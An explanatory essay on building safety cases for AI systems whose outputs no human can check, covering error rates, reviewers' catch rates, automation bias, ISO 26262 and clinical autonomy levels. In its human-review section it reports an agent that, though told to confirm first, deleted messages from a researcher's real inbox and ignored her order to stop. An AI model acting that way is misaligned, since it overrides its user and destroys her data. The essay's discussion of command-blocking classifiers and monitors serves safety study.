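# Safety cases for AI deployed where no human can check its outputs

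## What is a safety case, and when can no human check an AI's outputs?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft write them, usually before a major decision such as whether to start up a plant. Someone else reviews the argument, and a board or regulator then decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a system as presumed unsafe until someone gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. The writer must therefore explain why passing a set of tests makes the outcome acceptable, rather than only list the tests passed.

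A claim in a safety case is an assertion that could be true or false. For example, *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), includes the claim that reactor fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to the evidence, and the evidence is the supporting facts, such as test results, calculations and operating records. Assumptions are what the writer takes as given. The operating domain is the range of conditions, users and tasks for which the case holds. For autonomous systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) also asks for a separate claim about what happens outside that domain.

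Take an invented example: a rural clinic with a nurse, a camera and no eye specialist. Software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, which can blind a patient who goes untreated. The nurse refers anyone the software flags to a distant hospital and sends everyone else home. A very short safety case might run like this:

- Claim: in this clinic, the software sends home no more than 3 people with the disease for every 1,000 it screens.
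- Argument: about 20 in every 1,000 patients here have the disease, and the software misses one in ten of them, so it should miss about 2.
- Evidence: a trial in which specialists examined the same patients as the software, and a survey of how common the disease is in the district.
- Assumptions and operating domain: adults with diabetes, the same model of camera as in the trial, and a disease that stays about as common as the survey found it.

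Real safety cases have many layers of claims and can be very long. But even with this simple one, a critic can ask whether the trial was large enough, whether a busy nurse's photographs look like the trial's, and how old the survey is.

### Hazards, harms and the two kinds of error

Hazard, harm and risk have narrower meanings in safety cases than in everyday speech. The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines a hazard as a thing or situation with the potential to cause injury, ill-health or death, or damage to property or the environment, and harm as the adverse effect on people. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. In the clinic, the hazard is a wrong all-clear and the harm is lost sight. A wrong all-clear does not always lead to blindness, since the patient may get a correct result at next year's visit,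 so the risk depends on more than the software's error rate.

The software can clear someone who has the disease (a false negative) or refer someone who does not (a false positive). If we also assume that it wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, the example's figures imply the following results for 1,000 patients.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 18 | 49 (false positives) | 67 |
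| Software gives the all-clear | 2 (false negatives) | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software finds, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to either. This software is right for 949 of 1,000 patients, while a program that cleared everyone would be right for 980 but miss all 20 people with the disease.

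Neither figure is enough to show whether the claim is true, because the number of misses also depends on how many patients have the disease. If the same software is used outside its operating domain, in a district where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it misses 10 of those 100 at 90% sensitivity, more than three times what the claim allows.

Many programs give a probability along with a verdict. Calibration is how well those probabilities match actual outcomes. If a program puts the chance of disease at 30% for each of 40 patients, about 12 of them should have it. If only 4 do, the program is badly calibrated, though it may still rank patients in the right order. Calibration is important when a system has to decide for itself which cases are too uncertain to answer.

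The clinic never sees this table. The nurse sees only 67 referrals and 933 all-clears. Doctors at the hospital will discover that 49 of the referrals were needless. The two wrong all-clears are more dangerous, but those patients have gone home, and without a specialist, no one knows who they are.

### From reactors to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The change was part of a move away from detailed rules. A regulator would set the goal, and the operator, who knew the plant best, would choose how to meet it and show that its measures were enough. Other industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters: the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha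 explosion, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. The defence sector adopted them too, and papers on AI still use the Ministry of Defence's definition.

A safety case can be worthless. In 2006, 14 people died when the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, even though the Nimrod had a safety case. ONR's guide reproduces the main criticisms from Charles Haddon-Cave's review. Poor safety cases of this kind were written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to find out what might make it unsafe. Operators at the aircraft's base had never heard of the original Nimrod safety case, which was available in full at only one computer terminal. There is also little hard evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted them because they look sensible, and Buhl and colleagues add that better evidence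 would be difficult to produce. A safety case should therefore reassure readers only if its argument is sound.

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, grew quickly in 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made them a research topic that year, and *Safety cases at AISI* describes its plan to sketch cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies. Buhl and colleagues offered an early sketch, in which the developer must show that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. One safeguard in the sketch is an AI monitor that reports suspected misuse to a member of staff, so it still relies on a person.

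The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers tend to test a finished model and then argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. They say aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and an engine's safety case remains under review until the engine leaves service. This continuing review is harder for AI. ONR expects a full review of a nuclear safety case at least every ten years, whereas the supplier of a language model may change it without telling the organisation whose product depends on it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

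Regulation of driverless cars has come closest to making safety cases a legal requirement. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for these cars. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built on a safety-case approach. The regulation for vehicle approvals is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and then circulated it, with six months for countries to object.

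### Four reasons why nobody can check

Habli and colleagues observe that designers who automated part of a dangerous job have, until now, usually relied on human oversight as a central safeguard. This oversight can take two forms. In an output check, someone reviews a single output and can stop it before it takes effect. In expert fallback, a competent person takes over a case that the system cannot handle. Both can be missing, for reasons different enough to require different arguments.

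The rural clinic has no expert available. Habli and colleagues cite the OECD as saying that millions of people live hours from the nearest health facility. With enough money and a working connection, a specialist in a city could read each day's batch of photographs. A developer who argues that no expert is available should expect to be asked why nobody has arranged this.

In traffic, even an expert driver riding as a passenger has too little time to check an automated car's decisions. At 50 kilometres an hour the car covers about 14 metres every second, and a passenger who looks up from a book has to understand the scene and act within a second or two. European Union rules on driver assistance, published in EUR-Lex, allow only an automated driving system to let the driver disengage, because only such a system can by definition manage every situation reasonably expected in its operating domain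 without the driver's help.

Software agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages. They can produce more outputs than people can check, even if each one is easy to judge. Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. Reviewing them all would take nearly 1,700 hours a day, or more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. The company could have people approve only the riskiest actions, but something other than a person would have to pick those out, and the safety case would have to cover its mistakes.

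The remaining reason is that an output may be beyond human judgement. Suppose an AI system designs a new cipher with a flaw that no living cryptographer would find in a lifetime of trying. The check fails even though an expert is available, there is plenty of time and there is only one output. Lee and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, in which evaluators have no stable "ground truth", meaning a settled right answer to grade against. Evaluators then show that the AI is no worse than an existing system, which may never have been formally assessed, or rely on stand-ins such as expert consensus. These are weaker grounds than a known answer, and they get weaker as experts lose the ability to tell a good output from a bad one.

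A deployment can have several of these problems at once. For example, a large fleet of driverless cars also makes far too many decisions for anyone to read. Identifying the reason is still useful because the remedies differ. More staff would solve the clinic's problem and reduce the agent company's, but wouldn't help with the car or the cipher.

### Checking, auditing and watching outcomes

"Human oversight" can mean three different activities, and losing one does not mean losing all three. Of these, only checking outputs can prevent the particular error in front of the reviewer.

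An audit checks a sample of outputs afterwards. A specialist who visits the clinic once a month cannot stop a wrong all-clear when the nurse gives it, but she can review a random batch of old photographs and estimate how often the software is wrong. Engineers can do the same with recorded drives. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that new United Nations rules require driverless cars to carry equipment that stores safety-relevant data. The agent company can have people read 500 of the day's 200,000 actions. Audits can therefore work when there is too little time to check each output or there are too many outputs to check, and when experts are scarce, as long as one is sometimes available. They don't help with the cipher, because an auditor can judge it no better than a checker could. They are also bad at finding rare errors. If the visiting specialist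 reads 100 of the clinic's 933 all-clears, chosen at random, she has about a one in five chance of seeing at least one of the two missed patients.

Monitoring aggregate outcomes is easier because no one has to judge any individual output. Someone counts events, such as crashes per million kilometres or cases of blindness in a district, and compares the count with what the safety case predicted. UN News reports that manufacturers of driverless cars will have to monitor and report performance continuously after release. The Ministry of Defence likewise requires its contractors to go back to the safety case when the actual risk to life turns out to be significantly higher than estimated. This can work even for the cipher, since a wave of break-ins would eventually reveal the flaw, but only after the harm was done.

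Both methods act too late to protect the first people harmed, but they can limit how long a fault goes on doing damage if the damage is noticeable. A crash is usually obvious. The Ministry of Defence warns that with some systems, especially those that operate remotely, it may not be obvious whether or where an incident has occurred, and it recommends automatic logging for that reason. A log of the clinic's own results would not be enough. Someone would also have to record which patients in the district later lose their sight, and match their names to the photographs that the software passed.

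## How much protection does a human check give?

A human check protects people only from the errors that the reviewer catches. The rate of errors that remains is:

residual error rate = AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI system makes 100 dangerous errors in every 10,000 cases, a rate of 1%. A reviewer who catches 90% of them leaves 10, a residual error rate of 0.1%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% leaves about 86, or 0.86%. Removing either reviewer returns the rate to 1%, but removing the first loses far more protection.

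| Catch rate | Errors left per 10,000 cases | Errors if the check is removed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 100 times as many |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times as many |
| 60% | 40 | 2.5 times as many |
| 39% | 61 | 1.6 times as many |
| 13.6% | 86 | 1.16 times as many |
| 5% | 95 | 1.05 times as many |

The formula treats all errors as equally easy to catch, which they rarely are. It also assumes that reviewers never replace a right output with a wrong one. Suppose the reviewer who catches 90% of errors also overturns 1 in every 100 correct outputs. In 10,000 cases she stops 90 dangerous errors and adds 99 of her own, so patients would be better off without her. She does more good than harm only if she overturns fewer than 1 in 110 correct outputs. This is a concern in medicine. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies, people distrusted and overrode algorithmic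 advice even after hearing that it was more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. Wrongly overturning outputs matters less for a software agent's commands, because refusing a safe command usually only causes a delay.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The catch rate of 13.6% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in manual mode it asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic wanted to know whether a classifier that automatically decides which commands may run would be at least as safe as a typical user. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced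 the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never caused anything dangerous to run.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

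Anthropic also compared the two command by command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. If the testers had caught the classifier's misses at the same rate as they caught dangerous commands overall, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to treat a person and a program as independent checks.

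The 13.6% figure may not hold for other reviewers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no stake in the code. Someone whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and reviewers might do even worse with subtle ones. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

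Records of ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe, so we can't calculate a catch rate from this. A more informative figure is that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, so the human catch rate for individual commands in those sessions is zero.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar behaviour in 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

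### Doctors who see wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. In experiments, wrong advice can mislead doctors even though they usually have only a few cases to review and some time to think.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but not nearly enough to make the very experienced radiologists a reliable check.

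Training in the weaknesses of AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

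These averages don't show how much damage each wrong recommendation did. The scores cover all six cases, but the advice was unaltered in three of them. If the planted errors did no harm in those three, the gap in the other three was about twice the average. Using the AI was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closer to measuring a catch rate. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then look at an AI's answer with its cited sources, and then answer again. The AI raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (64.6%). When physicians thought that at least one citation supported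 the AI's wrong answer, they kept their right answer in 8 of 23 cases. The study did not assign good and bad citations at random, so it can't prove that the citations changed physicians' minds, but it suggests that the most dangerous errors are those that come with convincing evidence.

Another study found doctors much harder to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* and MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* both describe an experiment in which lay people and primary care clinicians diagnosed skin disease with help from AI. When the AI was wrong but explained itself fluently, lay people's accuracy fell by about 21%, while the clinicians' held steady. Expertise can't be the whole explanation. All 46 participants in the study by Chanda and colleagues worked in dermatology, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after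 their residency. Even so, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one.

The evidence is more discouraging about replacing a missing expert with a less qualified checker. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, and correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

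### The credit given to an operator answering an alarm

Chemical plants and refineries have long had to quantify human reliability. If the pressure in a tank rises too far, for example, an alarm sounds and an operator has to close a valve. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says people typically assume that, in a well-designed system, the operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. That is a catch rate of 90%, or a tenfold reduction in risk. A plant that takes exceptional care over its alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them, may be able to claim one failure in a hundred, but no better.

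A plant that claims more risk reduction from operators' responses to alarms must meet stricter requirements. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that reduces risk by up to a factor of ten is a low-integrity safety function. Above ten, the alarm and the operator's response count as a safety instrumented system, which has its own engineering standard. A plant also cannot count its operators twice. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) notes that the standard allows a plant to claim less than a tenfold risk reduction for its basic control system, and that this system includes the operators' actions. According to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors*, some companies claim nothing for human response, partly because it is so hard to measure how often people at a site make mistakes.

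The tenfold credit depends on conditions that few reviewers of AI outputs work under. According to industry guidance quoted by HSE, the response to a safety-related alarm should be simple, written down, always the same, and practised by the operator. The alarm should stay in view while it is active, and the plant should state and verify the operator's workload. Most importantly, an alarm signals that something is wrong, whereas a permission prompt looks much the same whether the command is safe or dangerous.

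In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each and a coding agent to do the work. In some tasks the agent's code failed a visible check, and a comment explained the problem. In others the code was just as wrong but passed the check. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that passed the check (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed such a defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

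A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that an occasional alarm may not keep reviewers alert.

A developer who borrows the 90% figure for routine approvals could therefore badly underestimate how many errors get past review. With an AI that errs in 1% of cases, the developer would report a residual error rate of 0.1% in the safety case. If the reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the true rate would be more than eight times higher.

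### Where human review works better

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, but only 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic. This suggests that people read the plans, although they may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative things that agents show for approval, while most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

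People can review single actions fairly well if they understand them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. The prompts described every action in plain language, including the data, recipient or money involved. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Like Anthropic's testers, they had nothing real at stake, so that can't fully explain why the testers did so badly.

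Yan's result may overstate how well human reviewers perform, because more than a third of the actions were overreach, which kept giving participants reasons to pay attention. A reviewer whose AI is wrong in 1% of cases has far fewer such reasons. The medical trials have the same weakness, since the AI was wrong in 3 of 6 cases in one and 12 of 40 in another.

Cutting the number of prompts doesn't necessarily help. Yan had another 35 people set rules in advance for what the assistant could do. Most of their rules required it to ask first, and they got about 11 prompts instead of 18. Yet they approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on every action individually. The experiment was not designed to show why.

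Reviewers also do better when they have something independent to compare the output with. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians wrote down their own answers before they saw the AI's. When the AI's answer was wrong and they judged that none of its sources supported it, those who had answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Time probably matters too. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

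Finally, a human check only protects if the reviewer's refusal stops the action. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A safety case can't claim any protection from a reviewer who can't stop the agent, however many errors she notices.

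## How does the argument change when the human check is removed?

Suppose the eye clinic's software were weaker than in the earlier example and wrongly cleared 6 of the 20 people in every 1,000 who have the disease. The clinic could still claim that it sends home no more than 3 people per 1,000 with the disease undetected if an eye specialist in a distant city read every photograph before the patient left and caught at least half of the software's misses. If she resigned and nobody replaced her, the clinic would lose most of its argument for that claim.

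| With the specialist | Without her |
|---|---|
| The software wrongly clears no more than 6 people per 1,000. | Stricter: no more than 3 per 1,000, because nobody corrects its errors. |
| She is competent: she catches at least half of the wrong all-clears. | Falls away. The software's own error rate has to be low enough. |
| She has time: she reads every photograph before the patient leaves. | Falls away. New claim: someone finds failures later, soon enough to limit the harm. |
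| She can intervene: the nurse sends nobody home until she has signed. | Falls away. New claim: the system reaches a safe state unaided. |
| Unwritten: she would notice a photograph that the software was never meant to judge. | Falls away. New claim: the operating domain has clear bounds, and the system detects when it leaves them. |
| Unwritten: as the patient's doctor, she answers for mistakes. | Falls away. New claim: a named organisation answers for harm. |

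The two unwritten claims are easy to overlook. A developer who compares error rates with and without the specialist will see that the software has to find 17 of the 20 patients instead of 14, but may forget that the specialist also spotted a child's eye among the adults'.

The first version may have been false all along, because the developer relied on her to catch dangerous errors and nobody had measured how often she did. If she caught only 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, about 5 wrong all-clears per 1,000 would get past her.

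Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) write in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that when AI replaces a person, developers can no longer count on someone qualified to respond safely to unusual situations. Developers have to argue instead that the system will meet its safety requirements by itself, in all the conditions they anticipate, for as long as it operates.

### Leaving the operating domain

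SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, covers the new claims about the operating domain and the safe state in the most detail. It advises developers to study the system's surroundings and decisions more systematically than they would if an operator could handle unforeseen events. For each decision, an analyst sets out the actual situation, the situation as the system represents it, and the actions the system could take next. A robot may drive into an obstacle that it failed to detect. But accurate perception alone doesn't make a system safe, because an insulin pump may correctly detect that a patient's blood sugar has risen and still leave the dose unchanged.

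SACE then requires three claims about leaving the operating domain: the system detects when it is leaving, it stays safe enough outside, and it crosses the boundary safely in either direction. Some boundaries are easy to detect. Hawkins and colleagues mention software that can look for tumours only in patients aged 40 to 45 or 65 to 85, because of its training data. A program could check the patient's age in the record. The boundary is harder to detect for a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, because rain can turn to sleet and then to snow with no clear moment of change.

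Developers can work around this with proxy measurements and safety margins. A car that cannot measure heavy rain directly might treat the fastest setting of its automatic wipers as its limit. A drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. Hawkins and colleagues say that perfect recognition of the boundary will not be possible, and that tests may not be enough where the boundary is complicated, because they only sample it.

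Once outside, the system needs a strategy for keeping the risk as low as it can. A submersible that sinks too deep can rise. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can turn its panels to the sun, point its antenna at the earth and wait for commands. The eye clinic's software has no equivalent, because a patient's disease continues even if the software switches itself off. At best, it can refer everyone whose photograph it cannot read, which helps only if the hospital has room for them.

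SACE allows a handover to a human where possible, but Hawkins and colleagues give reasons to be wary of it. Drivers have taken around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. At 50 km/h, a car covers nearly 500 metres in that time. People also lose skills they rarely use, and an operator who misunderstands what the system is doing may override it when it is behaving safely.

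A developer could follow SACE completely and still have gaps in the new argument. The guidance covers work done before deployment, so it doesn't show how anyone will find failures later. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance.

### Who answers for harm

Hawkins and colleagues point out that responsibility matters because the engineers who build an automated car judge whether its risk is acceptable, while passengers and other road users bear that risk. In medicine, according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing governance frameworks do not make clear who is accountable when an AI-supported action contributes to a patient's harm.

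Utah may set out in law who is responsible when AI treats patients and what counts as human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft that the state's AI office posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. The draft would hold a company whose AI treats patients responsible as a healthcare provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. Review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before it reached that patient, so a monthly audit of old photographs would not qualify. The office has asked for comments and says the text is "not set in stone".

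Naming a responsible company gives the injured patient someone to claim against and gives the company a reason to make fewer errors, but it doesn't prevent the next wrong all-clear. It may also give the company a reason not to look for errors, so a safety case needs a separate commitment to find and report failures.

### The missing driver in ISO 26262

Car engineers have a formal way to account for a human's ability to prevent harm. ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. For each hazardous event, engineers rate three things:

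- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 to E4, which is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous;
- controllability, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), which is how well an average driver could avoid the harm.

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. D carries the strictest requirements. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives a shortcut: add the three numbers. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower or any rating is zero, the event needs only ordinary quality management. For an event that could kill and that arises in a very common driving situation, controllability makes all the difference:

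| Controllability | Severity + exposure + controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | One rating is zero | Quality management only |
| C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
| C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

Schildbach expects the controllability rating to generally rise to C3 once the car no longer needs a driver to watch the road, because the person inside may be blind or have no driving licence. The level for this event would then rise from B to D if drivers could easily have controlled it, or from no special requirements to D if it had been rated C0.

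*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) rates every hazardous event in a fully automated car as C3, because nobody expects the driver to take control. A C3 rating doesn't always lead to ASIL D. The paper's example of a car that loses steering control on a highway is rated ASIL C, so its severity and exposure must have added up to 6 instead of the maximum of 7. If a driver could easily have controlled the car, the same event would have been rated ASIL A.

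The standard's guidance gives rough numbers for these classes. At least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm at C1, at least 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3. The comparison with people who review AI outputs is loose, but most of the catch rates in the previous section would fall into C3, the same class an engineer would assign if there were no driver.

The stricter level can make up for the loss of the driver almost exactly. Schildbach reports that a component can qualify on its record in use if it has had at most 100 incidents per billion hours at level B, or 1 at level D. If a driver avoids harm in 99 of every 100 incidents, the level B limit allows one case of harm per billion hours. With no driver, the single incident allowed at level D also leads to one case of harm. The match is less close for random hardware failures, where the target tightens only tenfold between B and D, from 100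 to 10 per billion hours.

When a car no longer has a human driver, existing parts that the automated system relies on must meet higher safety integrity levels than their designers planned for, so engineers have to analyse them again (*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, 2020). Schildbach also notes that ISO 26262 tacitly treats a car as safe once it detects a fault and turns the faulty function off. That works while someone is driving, but an automated car has to keep operating until it reaches a safe state.

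A car with a driver can still lack a human check if the driver isn't paying attention. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency, assessed hazards separately for each level of driving automation. For cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision, it considered both an attentive driver and an inattentive one. One experiment it cites found that a distracted driver might start steering about 0.7 seconds after a warning, but other studies suggested that the driver's attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road.

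In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) argue that the controllability rating cannot apply directly when there is no driver, and question whether engineers should use it at all. They propose measuring how reliably the car hands control to a backup system and reaches a safe state in time. Each claim would have to state the driving conditions, the type of fault, the time limit, the number of trials and a cautious estimate of the success rate. A backup can perform worse on the road than its design suggests, for example when a car designed to pull over finds the shoulder blocked. Several of these researchers work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, and the proposal is not part of the standard. But it fills a real gap, because a C3 rating calls for more rigorous prevention of the fault without showing whether anything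 can do what the driver used to do.

ISO 26262 is also too narrow to serve as a model for AI in general, because it covers only malfunctions. When the clinic's software misses a diseased eye, it fails without malfunctioning, because it works as its developers trained it to but not well enough. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with this kind of failure in cars.

### Arguments about the whole system

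UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to argue directly that the product is safe. Shinde and colleagues describe it as non-prescriptive. Developers must provide evidence on matters such as how well the fallback works, but they can choose the design. This suits systems with no human operator, since there is no driver's rating to adjust, but the quality of the result depends heavily on who writes and reviews the case.

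The BIG argument, by Habli and colleagues, combines arguments about ethics, the safety of the whole system and the AI model inside it, with separate treatment for single-purpose and general-purpose models. In the system argument, human oversight is one way to control risk, alongside redundancy, diversity and monitoring. Without human oversight, the developer has to show that the other controls are enough. The system argument builds on SACE, and the ethics argument adds something SACE leaves out, which is whether the people affected, or a regulator on their behalf, accept the trade-off. In the clinic, that might mean asking patients whether they would rather have screening that misses some disease than no screening.

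Medicine now has a proposal of its own. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide clinical AI into five levels. In the eye clinic, they might look like this:

| Level | Example in the clinic |
|---|---|
| A0, informational support | The software displays a patient's earlier photographs. |
| A1, advisory decision support | It suggests to a doctor whether to refer the patient. |
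| A2, human-confirmed execution | It prepares a referral, and a doctor approves it before it goes out. |
| A3, bounded delegated action | It refers patients or sends them home by itself, within set limits. |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | It manages each patient's screening over the years and adjusts the plan itself. |

The human check is removed between A2 and A3, when the AI begins to act without a person authorising each case. Liu and Liu propose two documents for this. An "automation scope of practice" records what the AI may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital defines what a nurse may do. An "autonomy safety case" connects that authority to evidence from the particular deployment and states the remaining risks. If the conditions no longer hold, the system should withhold the action, drop to a lower level or suspend the activity.

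Each level applies to a particular task and action, so one program can have several levels. The clinic could let the software refer patients by itself but still require a doctor to approve every all-clear, because a needless referral does less harm than a missed disease. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar split by patient, in which the AI would act alone on patients who meet set criteria and support clinicians with the rest. The safety case would also have to show that the criteria put patients in the right group.

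*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition. This agreement suggests that the boundary is sensible, but does not establish how much evidence a developer needs to cross it. Liu and Liu illustrate their levels with documented systems and hypothetical cases, and say these examples do not show that delegated action is safe. They also consider greater autonomy optional, so a clinic could reasonably stop at level A1 or A2.

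Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, argue that competence is necessary but not sufficient for AI that acts physically on patients, such as a robot that repositions someone in bed. How much the AI may do should also depend on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat its effects, and contain the consequences. This test is also useful for the clinic's software, although the software does not act physically on patients. The harm from a wrong all-clear may be treatable if someone discovers it within a few months, but without a specialist, nobody can detect the error on the day it is made.

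### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

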